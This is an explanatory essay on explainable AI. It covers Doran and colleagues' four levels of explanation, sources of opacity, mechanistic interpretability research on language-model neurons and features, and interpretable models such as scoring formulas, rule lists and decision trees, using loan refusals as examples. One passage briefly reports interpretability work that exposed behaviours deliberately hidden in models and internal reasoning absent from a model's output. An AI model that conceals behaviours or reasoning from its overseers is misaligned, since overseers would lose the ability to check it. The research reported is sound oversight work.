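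An *explanatory* system formulates a line of reasoning about its decision, using input features that people understand, so users no longer have to piece together the reasoning themselves. Doran and colleagues think that leaving this work to people can be dangerous, because analysts with different background knowledge may explain the same decision differently. For example, one loan officer might take "debt ratio, missed payments" to mean that the applicant is careless with money, and another that she earns too little.

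### Two separate improvements on opacity

Comprehensible systems come after interpretable ones in this list but do not build on them. The paper's diagram uses arrows to present both as improvements on opaque systems. An interpretable system must be transparent, while a comprehensible one can remain a black box as long as it emits symbols the user can reason about.

Doran and colleagues illustrate this with a doctor, whom most people regard as a black box that turns symptoms and test results into a diagnosis. When she talks to a patient, she mentions a few high-level indicators from the tests without explaining how the tests work, so she behaves like a comprehensible system. When she talks to other doctors, she can outline in technical terms how the symptoms and results led to the diagnosis, and they can check whether she weighed the evidence sensibly. The preferable type depends on the user's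 background and purpose.

The definitions of the first three levels depend only on whether the user can see and follow the system's workings and whether the system emits symbols with its output. These two properties are independent, and real systems exist for all four combinations.

**Neither.** The Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract was in this position. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, reports that an Austrian court had found Dun & Bradstreet in breach of data-protection law. The firm had not given her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, or even adequate reasons for withholding it.

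**Visible workings, no symbols.** The United States ranks most candidates for a liver transplant aged 12 and over by a published formula, according to OPTN's *MELD Calculator*, a page from the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which oversees the waiting list. *Comparison of Mortality Prediction*, a study of Korean patients with cirrhosis, gives the current version, MELD 3.0, as:

score = 6 + 1.33 (if female) + 4.56 ln(bilirubin) + 0.82 (137 − sodium) − 0.24 (137 − sodium) ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 ln(INR) + 11.14 ln(creatinine) + 1.85 (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 (3.5 − albumin) ln(creatinine)

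Here ln is the natural logarithm, INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and the other quantities are blood test results. A doctor can calculate exactly how a change in a test result would affect the score. If a patient's bilirubin doubles from 2 to 4 while her sodium is 137, her score rises by about 3.2 points. If her sodium is 127, the same doubling adds only about 1.5 points, because one term in the formula combines bilirubin and sodium.

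But nobody could tell from the formula why women get 1.33 extra points. OPTN's *Improving Liver Allocation* explains that creatinine, which doctors use to judge how well the kidneys work, is lower in people with little muscle. The earlier score therefore tended to underestimate women's risk of dying on the waiting list. The formula as printed also doesn't show that candidates aged 12 to 17 get the same points whatever their sex.

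**Hidden workings, with symbols.** Consumer credit scores are an example. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes notices that a person might receive with a score from a major rating agency, whose calculation is proprietary. One notice says she is doing well by using less than 30% of her available credit and adds "The lower the better." Another says that having fewer than five open accounts can make her look riskier. Chen and colleagues think the notices seem contradictory. They could both be true, since she could open more accounts and hardly use them, but she can't tell from the notices whether that would raise her score.

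**Visible workings, with symbols.** Chen and colleagues built a credit-risk model of this kind, using about 10,000 applications for credit secured on a home. It groups 23 features into subscales, scores each subscale, and combines the results. An interactive display shows the whole computation. For example, an applicant with an external risk estimate of 33 gets 1.799 points for that feature and can see the five numbers that add up to this total.

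The system also emits symbols. It lists the factors that mattered most, finds similar past cases, and produces summaries. For example, one summary is that the model predicted default for all 594 other past applicants whose credit records had an average age below 48 months. That summary describes a pattern in the model's predictions and is not a step in the calculation. An applicant can't tell the two apart in the rating agency's notices, but here she can compare the summary with the model itself.

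| | No symbols with the output | Symbols with the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Workings hidden** | *Opaque:* the Austrian credit assessment | *Comprehensible:* a proprietary credit score with notices |
| **Workings visible** | *Interpretable:* the MELD 3.0 liver score | *Interpretable and comprehensible:* the model by Chen and colleagues |

Doran and colleagues have no separate name for the bottom right-hand cell, although it is the one that most applicants would presumably choose.

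### Where the explanatory system comes in

The explanatory system has no cell of its own. Doran and colleagues propose building such a system by adding two components to a comprehensible system. The first is a *knowledge base*, which records how the concepts named by the symbols relate to each other in the relevant field. The second is a *reasoning engine*, a program that combines the symbols with the knowledge base to deduce how the symbols relate to the decision.

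Suppose a lender's system refuses a loan and emits "debt ratio, missed payments". The knowledge base might record that someone who spends half her income on debts has little left for another repayment, and that people who have recently missed payments are more likely to miss more. The engine could deduce from these facts that the applicant would probably struggle to repay a new loan, and give this as the explanation for the refusal.

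The fourth level therefore extends the right-hand column of the table. It needs symbols but not visible workings, so a "truly explainable" system could still be a black box. The applicant would then receive a sound argument from the symbols to the refusal, but it might have little in common with what the network calculated. If the lender attached the same engine to an open model like Chen and colleagues', the applicant could check the argument against the calculation. Doran and colleagues also mention research on extracting symbolic rules from neural networks, which could tie the reasoning more closely to the workings. The paper doesn't report building or testing any such system.

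### Comprehensible does not mean comprehensive

A comprehensible system, the third level, is one whose symbols a person can make sense of. The name is easy to misread because the symbols need not cover everything that went into the decision. Doran and colleagues state that they do not require completeness and that it might not even be desirable. In their example, a doctor may simplify a complex diagnosis to fit what the patient already believes, even if those beliefs are not entirely accurate, or leave out worrying details that make no difference to the treatment.

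Other researchers define "comprehensibility" differently. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define it as a learning algorithm's ability to represent what it has learned in a form people can understand, which would cover a readable decision tree that emits no symbols. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) uses it for any system's ability to present information in an understandable format. The 2017 meaning has not become standard, so a contract that requires a "comprehensible" system would need to define the word.

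### System, access and user

A weakness of the scheme is that it mixes facts about the system with facts about who may look inside it and what they can understand. If the lender prints its short formula in the refusal letter, the formula is interpretable to an applicant who can do the arithmetic. If the lender instead licenses the same formula from a supplier that keeps it secret, the formula is opaque. For an applicant who can't do the arithmetic, the printed formula is visible but not interpretable. It may even be opaque to her, since Doran and colleagues also call a system opaque when inspecting it gives no insight. They partly acknowledge the problem, noting that a user's confidence in an interpretable system depends on how well she can understand it.

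Tomsett and colleagues define transparency as the extent to which a system provides information about its internal workings and training data, and explainability as the extent to which it can clarify the causes of its outputs. They define interpretability relative to a person, as the extent to which she gains and can use the information the system provides. By these definitions, the printed formula would be equally transparent to both applicants but interpretable to only one.

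Tomsett and colleagues also consider people whom the 2017 scheme overlooks. Doran and colleagues sort systems by what a user can see of the path from input to output, but the people whose data trained a system may not be its users. For example, a lender trains its model on the records of earlier borrowers, who never see a new applicant's result or any symbols that come with it. Tomsett and colleagues think that only transparency can help these borrowers understand how the lender uses their data.

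The four levels are still useful despite this objection, but each describes a system in relation to a particular person. As with the doctor, a lender's analysts may be able to interpret a model that gives the lender's customers only symbols.

### Whether the middle levels are really separate

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2021), in *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable*, accept much of the scheme but argue that comprehension implies interpretation, so a system can't be comprehensible without being interpretable. The disagreement is partly about words. The applicant has to interpret "debt ratio, missed payments" in the ordinary sense before she can comprehend it. But Doran and colleagues use "interpretable" for a system whose mathematical mapping she can follow, and she can understand those words without seeing the mapping.

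Barredo Arrieta and colleagues suggest that the scheme fits inside the more common division between transparent models and post-hoc explanations. Most cases do fit, but a vision system that learns to produce a caption along with its output is harder to place, because it emits symbols even though nobody applied a separate method to it after training. A black box with no explanation belongs on neither side of the division, though Doran and colleagues' scheme includes it.

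Markus and colleagues think that their fidelity requirement makes the split between interpretable and comprehensible systems unnecessary. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018), by Uckelman and Besold, who also co-wrote the 2017 paper, gives a reason to keep the split. It says a comprehensible system can be a "communicating black box", whose workings may be hidden but which must provide symbols that the user can reason with and act on. Such a system is meant to be useful to somebody, and fidelity alone doesn't measure that.

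This rests on the idea that what counts as an explanation depends on who is asking. "The algorithm said no" may be a true reason for refusing a loan, but Besold and Uckelman compare it to telling a child "Because I said so." A reason explains something only if it is relevant to the purpose of the question and enables the person to act in a more informed way. It need not be strictly true, but it should at least approximate the truth. For AI, they require an explanation to communicate effectively, to be accurate enough and truthful enough, and to leave the user feeling that her search for an explanation is over.

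Suppose a loan applicant could receive either of two short notices, one stating that her postcode counted against her and the other that her debt ratio did, and both are true of the same network. Markus and colleagues' criteria don't favour either notice, but she can pay off a debt more easily than she can move house. Besold and Uckelman's account explains why the notice about debt is more useful to her. It also explains why a perfectly faithful formula can fail as an explanation for someone who can't use it, although Markus and colleagues could reply that such a formula fails their separate test of interpretability.

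The reply shows that symbols need a standard of their own, but its standard for truth is too loose. Besold and Uckelman leave open how much truth an explanation needs, and a false notice could easily leave an applicant satisfied. The comparison with a doctor is misleading because a doctor who simplifies a diagnosis is usually acting in the patient's interests, whereas a lender may prefer a notice that discourages complaints. The Court of Justice's standard is stricter. It requires a description of "the procedure and principles actually applied", in a form that lets the customer understand which of her personal data the firm used and how. A lender with a communicating black box would have to meet both parts of that standard.

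## Opaque systems and what they hide

The opaque lender's one-word refusal might come from a short formula that the lender keeps secret, or from a large network that nobody at the lender can understand either. The reason the system is opaque determines what the applicant is missing and who could give it to her.

### Secrecy, lack of skill and scale

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell identifies three sources of opacity in machine learning. Companies and governments keep systems secret, most people lack the technical skill to read them, and learning algorithms calculate in a way that doesn't match human reasoning.

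The owner can end the secrecy by disclosing the system, either voluntarily or because a court or regulator orders it. If the system is simple, outsiders may be able to work it out without the owner's help. Suppose the hidden formula is a weighted sum of the four entries on the form plus a constant, and a broker knows how it turns a postcode into a number. If the lender returned a score with each decision, the broker could submit five suitably different forms and solve five linear equations for the four weights and the constant. If the lender returns only "approved" or "refused", the broker needs more forms but can still search for the income at which a refusal becomes an approval. Each form can halve the range that contains this income, so six forms narrow a £64,000 range to £1,000.

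Lack of skill is the easiest problem to fix. Better technical education would reduce it in the long run, and in the meantime the applicant can get help from a friend who is good at arithmetic.

The mismatch with human reasoning is harder to fix, because disclosing the weights or taking a programming course doesn't help. Nothing in training requires any group of weights to correspond to a human idea. Burrell gives the example of a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. A person might look for a closed loop or a horizontal bar, but the network doesn't divide the work into steps like these. The lender could switch to a model small enough to understand as built, or researchers could try to find out what the parts of the network do.

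In *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, Facchini and Termine think Burrell's list focuses too much on a system's inner structure. They add that the training data may be hidden, or too big to check, even when the model is open. They also describe *link opacity*, in which a model predicts an outcome well but doesn't give people the information they need to explain that outcome. Someone might work out how the bank's network uses postcodes and still need research on borrowers to learn whether living in an area makes people default or is merely correlated with something else that does.

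### What a person would need to know

Before Burrell explained why people lack knowledge of a system, the philosopher Paul Humphreys had defined that lack of knowledge. Under his 2009 definition, which Creel quotes in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, a process is *epistemically opaque* relative to a person X at a time t if X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements". Opacity therefore depends on the person and the time, so a process can be opaque to a trainee in March but not in June, once the trainee has learned the missing elements. Humphreys also allowed for processes so fast and complex that no human could learn all the relevant elements. For these, he advised scientists to stop insisting on transparency and improve their models by trial and error.

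Creel objects that speed is not the obstacle. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow live, but a person can read the logs afterwards. The size of a model matters more. Someone who read one weight a second, day and night, would need almost 32 years to read a billion, and still would not know how much each one contributed to a result.

Creel divides the missing knowledge into three parts, leaving aside secrecy and lack of skill to focus on what competent people with full access still don't understand.

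*Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. The lender with the short formula can provide it by printing the formula. Nobody can do this for a large neural network, because its developers know the training algorithm but not the algorithm that training produced. Hand-written programs can also lack functional transparency. Climate models, for example, accumulate kludges, which are local fixes that make the program run but have no theoretical basis. After enough of them, the manual may no longer describe the program accurately.

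*Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. A map of the program's parts and their interactions would provide it, though such maps are hard to draw for large programs. Creel's example comes from the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project whose scientists ran the same model in two standard software packages and got different results. This led them to coding errors unknown to other cosmologists. The example is slightly awkward for an advocate of transparency because the scientists noticed the problem by comparing outputs, though they had to read the code to fix it.

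*Run transparency* is knowledge of one particular run, including the data and the hardware. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, and studying the program would not reveal this. In the loan case, a clerk might type the applicant's debt ratio as 5.0 instead of 0.5, and the applicant would be refused even though the formula and the code are sound. A record of that day's inputs would expose the mistake, and keeping one is perhaps the cheapest kind of transparency a lender could offer.

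According to Creel, a system can have any one of these without the others, and one may be enough for a given purpose. For example, an applicant who suspects a typing error doesn't need to know the algorithm.

### One network and three people

The same language model can be more opaque to one person than to another, depending on their access and skills. If a company sells access to a model over the internet, a customer can vary her questions and see how the answers change, but she can't see the model's weights. If the company then publishes the weights, nothing changes for a customer who can't program, but a programmer can download the model, record every value inside it as it runs, and alter any of them. A specialist with the right tools can also find units that respond to a given subject, switch them off, and check whether the answer changes.

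Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that people use "opacity" both for a property of AI systems and for the situation of the people trying to understand them. The example supports the second use, since only the people and their access changed. Opacity also depends on what they want to know. Facchini and Termine point out that scientists who study human vision find deep neural networks more transparent than rule-based programs, because the networks can show how a system built a little like a brain might see. A molecular biologist who wants to know how a mutation causes a disease may find a network and a simple decision tree equally opaque, because neither reveals the biological mechanism.

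This doesn't make opacity a matter of opinion, because some gaps in knowledge are common to everybody. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has written that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that AI companies do not understand how their own creations work. Full access to a system is not enough to understand it, even for the people who built it. In *Seeing without knowing*, an article on holding algorithms accountable, Ananny and Crawford criticize equating seeing a system with knowing how it works.

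### Tracing a network from the inside

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to identify the computations inside a trained neural network, and it is aimed at the mismatch Burrell described. A *neuron* is a unit in the network that combines the numbers it receives into a single number, its activation. Neurons are the obvious starting point, but many of them respond to mixtures of things. Anthropic (2023) described a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding.

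Researchers therefore looked for better units. A common tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to rewrite the first one's activations as a short sum:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *x* is the list of activations at some point in the network, *b* is a constant, each *d* is a fixed pattern called a *feature*, and each *f* is a number measuring how strongly that feature is present. Training penalizes inaccurate reconstruction and the use of many features at once. There may be far more features than neurons, but only a few are active on any given word, so people often find features easier to name than neurons.

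A feature that is active whenever Texas comes up might still have no effect on the model's answer. Researchers therefore trace which features strengthen or weaken which later ones, then set a feature to zero or turn it up to check whether the output changes as the trace predicts. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* reports that artificially activating a feature changes a model's behaviour in predictable ways.

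Anthropic applied the whole procedure to one of its commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Lindsey, Gurnee and their colleagues built a stand-in for part of the model out of about 30 million features, and used it to draw graphs of how features affected each other on particular prompts. One prompt was an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which the model correctly completed with "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. So the model seemed to work out the state first and then its capital. To test this, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, which suggests that the model did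 not rely on the two-step reasoning alone.

The intervention makes this much better evidence than a plausible diagram would be. But the researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases were among the successes. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a fraction of the computation. They left out what determines which earlier words the model draws on, and they included error terms for what the stand-in did not reproduce. Analysing a short prompt could take a person several hours.

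### Whether single neurons make sense

In 2026 several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers could describe a language model's computations about as sparsely with its neurons as with learned features. If so, they can trace those computations directly, without first building a second network that might be inaccurate.

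Cammarata went much further in October in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped to popularize the old view, but now thinks it rested on misread evidence. The cat-and-car neuron, for example, was apparently responding to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. He retrained the same image network with later design improvements and found that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. In an open language model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of *neuron poles* (the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation, counted separately) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

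Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and admits that the percentages depend on what counts as one job, which is a serious qualification. For example, he describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He regards this as one job that grew, but a stricter judge might count two.

Anthropic researchers avoided part of this difficulty by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs that activate it seem unrelated, but its contribution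 is the same each time. They also found that facts are spread across neurons. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

Cammarata's colleagues then tested how well people or other models could describe what neurons do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a model that sends each piece of text to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and gave these to another model. From a description alone, that model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy test. In a harder one, they switched a neuron off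 and substituted activations guessed from its description, which repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do have several unrelated functions.

The sparsity figures all come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models, counting how many neurons each had to keep for each token (a word or piece of a word) so that the error rose by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has far more neurons. The number matters more than the share to anyone hoping to follow a calculation. The paper also found that the model from the original test needs about 12% of its active neurons, rather than 7.8%, when the count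 includes an expert that is always switched on.

Another critic, testingthewaters (2026), asks in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* which texts the results came from. Researchers look inside a model to predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations, so descriptions that work on ordinary text also need testing on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that are new to the model.

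*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, includes two further objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they need not conflict. A mechanic may know what nine in ten parts do without knowing why the engine stalls. The work on neurons has probably made a model's parts easier to name, but it hasn't shown that people can predict what hundreds of thousands of them will do together.

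### Whether a partly traced network is still opaque

The model is clearly still opaque to the applicant, because she doesn't see a researcher's diagram of the network unless the lender passes it on. Whether it is opaque to the researcher depends on the question. A researcher who has swapped Texas for California and seen "Sacramento" knows something about how the model produced that answer, so by Humphreys' definition, some of what was relevant to that output is no longer hidden.

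Creel gives a good reason not to extend this to the whole model. If following the path from one input to one output were enough, a program would count as transparent once somebody had traced the path that leads straight to an error message. A network with a quarter of its sampled prompts explained is therefore still an opaque system, though some of its outputs are no longer entirely opaque to specialists. If a lender's analysts had the same success rate with refusals, which nobody has shown, three in four refused applicants would still get no explanation of their refusal.

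Partial knowledge can still be useful. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained for the purpose. They also helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in models. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found internal reasoning that did not appear in a model's output.

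The large laboratories seem to have settled for this kind of progress. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems on which it could make measurable progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had mainly aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully, but it now gives more weight to work that could help with safety within 18 months. This is partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, and people still need to check what they are doing. Neither team is planning on having full understanding soon, though this doesn't prove that it is out of reach.

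### One label for two problems

The opaque level in Doran and colleagues' scheme covers both secret formulas and published networks that are hard to interpret. Doran and colleagues mention both causes, but the label doesn't distinguish them. A regulator who has learned only that a lender's system is "opaque" therefore doesn't know what to order. Disclosing a formula would show the regulator how it works, but disclosing a network would produce a very large file that specialists would need time to interpret, possibly without much success.

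Responsibility also differs between the two cases. A lender that hides a short formula could explain its refusals but has chosen not to. A lender with a network it can't follow may be unable to explain them even if it wants to, and its responsibility lies in the earlier decision to use the network for lending. It would be better to keep "opaque" as a level and require anyone who uses the word to say why the system is opaque and to whom. "Opaque to applicants because the supplier keeps it secret" is clumsy, but it suggests what to do next.

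### Opaque but well tested

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London argues that when medical knowledge of causes is patchy, verified accuracy should count for more than an explanation. He is responding to critics who say that doctors should not rely on systems whose reasoning nobody can explain. London replies that doctors have always relied on things they could not explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still give lithium to people with bipolar disorder without being sure why it helps. He thinks careful testing justifies these treatments. He adds that explanations have often misled doctors, since treatments with a convincing theory behind them have turned out in trials to be useless or harmful.

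London argues that hospitals should use a black box only for a specific task on which its developers have shown it to be accurate and reliable. He also warns against treating the associations it finds as causes. Predicting which patients will die, for example, does not show which treatment would save them. Facchini and Termine call this limitation link opacity, so London and his likely critics agree about it.

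Creel argues for transparency in response to Humphreys' advice to rely on trial and error, but her reasons also apply to London's proposal. She says that a record of success matters, but that the results of many computations can't be checked independently, so people have to look inside the computation to find errors. This argument is stronger for climate models than for medical diagnosis, where a biopsy or the course of the illness will often show whether the system was right. Creel also notes that doctors decline to use tools that give no reasons, even tools that reduce error. Their refusal is an obstacle to London's proposal, though it doesn't show that the doctors are right.

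The comparison with aspirin is weak because a doctor in 1950 who couldn't say how aspirin worked could still say why a particular patient should take it, such as to treat her headache. With an opaque diagnostic system, the reason for singling out a particular patient may be missing. Besold and Uckelman argue that a correct procedure is never sufficient when people are subject to its decisions, because they need to be able to accept a bad outcome personally as well as understand it. London could answer that most patients would prefer the more accurate diagnosis, which is surely true for a suspected tumour.

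An opaque system's errors are harder to detect in credit than in medicine. A hospital can follow up the patients a system declared healthy and find out how often it was wrong, but a lender never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. Its records may show that most of the people it accepted kept up their payments, but not whether it was right to reject the others.

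## Interpretable systems, whose calculation a person can follow

The second of the four lenders, the one with the interpretable system, uses a formula short enough to print in a refusal letter:

score = 1 + 0.05 × income − 4 × debt ratio − 0.8 × missed payments

Income is measured in thousands a year, and the lender approves any application that scores above 0. The postcode has a weight of zero, so it does not affect the score.

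### Working through the refusal

The applicant earns 30 thousand, has a debt ratio of 0.5 and has missed two payments. She starts with 1 point and gains 1.5 for her income, but loses 2 for her debts and 1.6 for her missed payments. Her score is −1.1, so the lender refuses her.

The lender can convert this score into a probability with the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e<sup>−score</sup>), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A score of −1.1 becomes about 0.25, so her estimated chance of repaying is one in four. The cutoff score of 0 becomes 0.5, so the lender approves people whose estimated chance of repaying is above one half. Statisticians call this kind of model a *logistic regression*.

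She can also find out what would have got her the loan. With everything else unchanged, she would have got it with no missed payments (a score of 0.5), a debt ratio below 0.225, or an income above 52 thousand. With one missed payment instead of two, she would have scored −0.3 and still been refused, but a debt ratio below 0.425 would then have been enough.

The formula also shows that each missed payment counts against every applicant as much as having 16 thousand less income or a debt ratio 0.2 higher.

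Comparing the weights to see which features matter most, as Doran and colleagues suggest, needs care. The weight on income looks tiny only because income is measured in thousands and takes large values, whereas a debt ratio is usually below 1. Even for one applicant, the ranking of features depends on what she is compared with. Her debts lowered her score more than her missed payments did. But if a typical applicant has a debt ratio of 0.4 and no missed payments, her debts put her only 0.4 points behind that person, and her missed payments 1.6 points behind.

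She can't tell from the formula why a missed payment takes off 0.8 points rather than 0.5. That number came from the records of earlier borrowers, which she hasn't seen. She also can't tell whether those records were accurate, whether income partly stands in for something like age, or why the lender set its cut-off at 0.

### Three ways to understand a model

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton uses "transparency" to mean understanding how a model works, not just having access to it, and distinguishes three kinds.

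*Simulatability*, in Lipton's sense, means that a person can take in the whole model at once and work through every step of a prediction in a reasonable time. The loan formula easily meets this definition, since it involves three multiplications and some addition.

*Decomposability* means that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. In the loan formula, for example, 0.8 is the number of points an applicant loses for each missed payment.

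*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Researchers can prove that training a linear model will arrive at a single solution, even on data they haven't seen yet. They have no such guarantee for deep neural networks, whose training methods work well for reasons nobody fully understands.

Later authors changed this scheme. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies algorithmic transparency to how a finished model produces an output, rather than to its training. Its example is the nearest-neighbour method, which finds the past case most similar to a new one and predicts the same outcome. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat the three kinds as nested, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent.

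The nesting doesn't hold under Lipton's original definitions. If the lender labelled its inputs *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, the applicant could still do the arithmetic, but she wouldn't know what the parts meant. She could also follow a small model without knowing how it was trained.

### The main types of model

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, assign sixteen interpretable methods to Lipton's three kinds of transparency. They list linear and additive models under decomposability, decision trees under simulatability, and nearest neighbours under algorithmic transparency.

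**Linear models** add up weighted inputs, as the loan formula does. A *scoring system* is a linear model with few inputs and small whole-number weights. Doctors have designed hundreds of them by hand. Rudin describes one, learned by a computer program, that predicts whether someone released from custody will be arrested again within three years. For example, it adds a point for people aged 18 to 24 at release and subtracts one for people aged 40 or over. Someone released at 45 with no earlier arrests scores −1, which corresponds to a risk of 11.9%, and a score of 2 corresponds to 73.1%.

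**Decision trees** only require an applicant to answer the questions on her own path, from the first question to the decision.

**Rule lists** are chains of "if" and "otherwise if". Rudin gives one for predicting arrest within two years:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
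- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This looks like a rule of thumb, but a program called CORELS learned it from data by minimizing

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

Here λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if that rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. CORELS took less than a minute to find the best possible list for this data by that measure.

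**Additive models** replace each weight with a curve:

score = *b* + *f*₁(income) + *f*₂(debt ratio) + *f*₃(missed payments)

The first missed payment might now lower the score by 0.2 points and the second by another 1.4, a difference the lender's formula can't express. The applicant looks up each of her three values on its own graph and adds the results. *FlagGAM* (2026), which proposes a model of this type, describes several ways to learn the curves. *Explainable boosting machines* build them from decision trees, and *neural additive models* use a neural network for each curve. Some additive models also let selected pairs of features have a joint effect.

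### Where the label stops fitting

Lipton argues that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not interpretable by nature, because a large enough one can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. A person who spent ten seconds on each term of a 500-term formula would need well over an hour to work through it, and by the end would hardly remember the first terms.

A decision tree can be enormous while each path through it stays short. A full tree that asks everyone 20 yes-or-no questions has over a million endpoints. An applicant can follow her 20 questions, but an inspector who wants to know how the tree treats everyone can't read a million paths. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and one based on the computation needed to make a prediction.

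Rudin uses the same fact. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who meets at least one of several hundred rules, such as "at least four bad past trades" or "a short credit history and at least one bad past trade". The lender can explain a refusal by showing the applicant one rule that she met. That rule is enough to justify the refusal under the model, but it may not be enough to show her what to change. If she met two rules and the lender showed her only one, she could fix that problem and still be refused.

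Correlated inputs can make even a short formula misleading. Suppose everyone pays 20% tax and the loan form asks for income both before and after tax. The lender could replace "0.05 × income" with "−0.05 × income before tax + 0.125 × income after tax". For the applicant, this gives −1.5 + 3 = 1.5, as before, and every other applicant's score also stays the same. But the negative weight on income before tax makes the formula appear to penalize people for earning more. Real features rarely duplicate each other exactly, but Rudin notes that when features are strongly correlated, very different linear models can perform equally well.

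Rudin regards this as an advantage because experts can choose whichever of the equally accurate models makes most sense to them. That seems reasonable for the experts, but it means the reason in the refused applicant's letter may depend partly on which model somebody at the bank preferred.

A weight can also change sign when a modeller adds or removes other features. In Lipton's example, the weight on flu vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Someone who sees only a positive weight could conclude that the vaccine causes flu.

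The inputs themselves may mean nothing to a reader. Linear models often need heavily processed features to match the accuracy of neural networks, which can work with fairly raw data. If the loan formula gave a weight of 2.3 to "the third component of spending behaviour", the applicant could do the multiplication without understanding what the component measures. Lipton therefore thinks that choosing between a linear model and a deep network often means choosing between an understandable training method and understandable inputs.

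### Decision trees that give too many reasons

A path through a tree looks like a ready-made explanation, but it can include conditions that have nothing to do with the outcome. Suppose another lender uses this tree:

1. Has the applicant missed any payments? If so, refuse. If not, go to question 2.
2. Is the debt ratio above 0.4? If so, refuse. If not, go to question 3.
3. Is income below 20 thousand? If so, refuse. If not, approve.

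A man with no missed payments, a debt ratio of 0.1 and an income of 15 thousand gets a refusal at question 3. His path is "no missed payments, debt ratio of 0.4 or less, income below 20 thousand". But his income alone was enough for a refusal, so it would be absurd to tell him that his good payment record was part of the reason.

*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) defines an explanation that leaves out such conditions. A set of conditions is sufficient if every input that meets them gets the same decision, whatever its other values. A sufficient set is an *abductive explanation* if removing any one condition would make it insufficient. The man's abductive explanation is "income below 20 thousand".

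Reordering the questions would only move the problem to another applicant. Izza and colleagues prove this for any model that gives a particular answer when at least one of *m* yes-or-no features is present. Every tree that reproduces such a model exactly has a path with *m* conditions, though one of them would be enough to determine the answer. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) found a redundant condition even in a textbook tree with only two questions.

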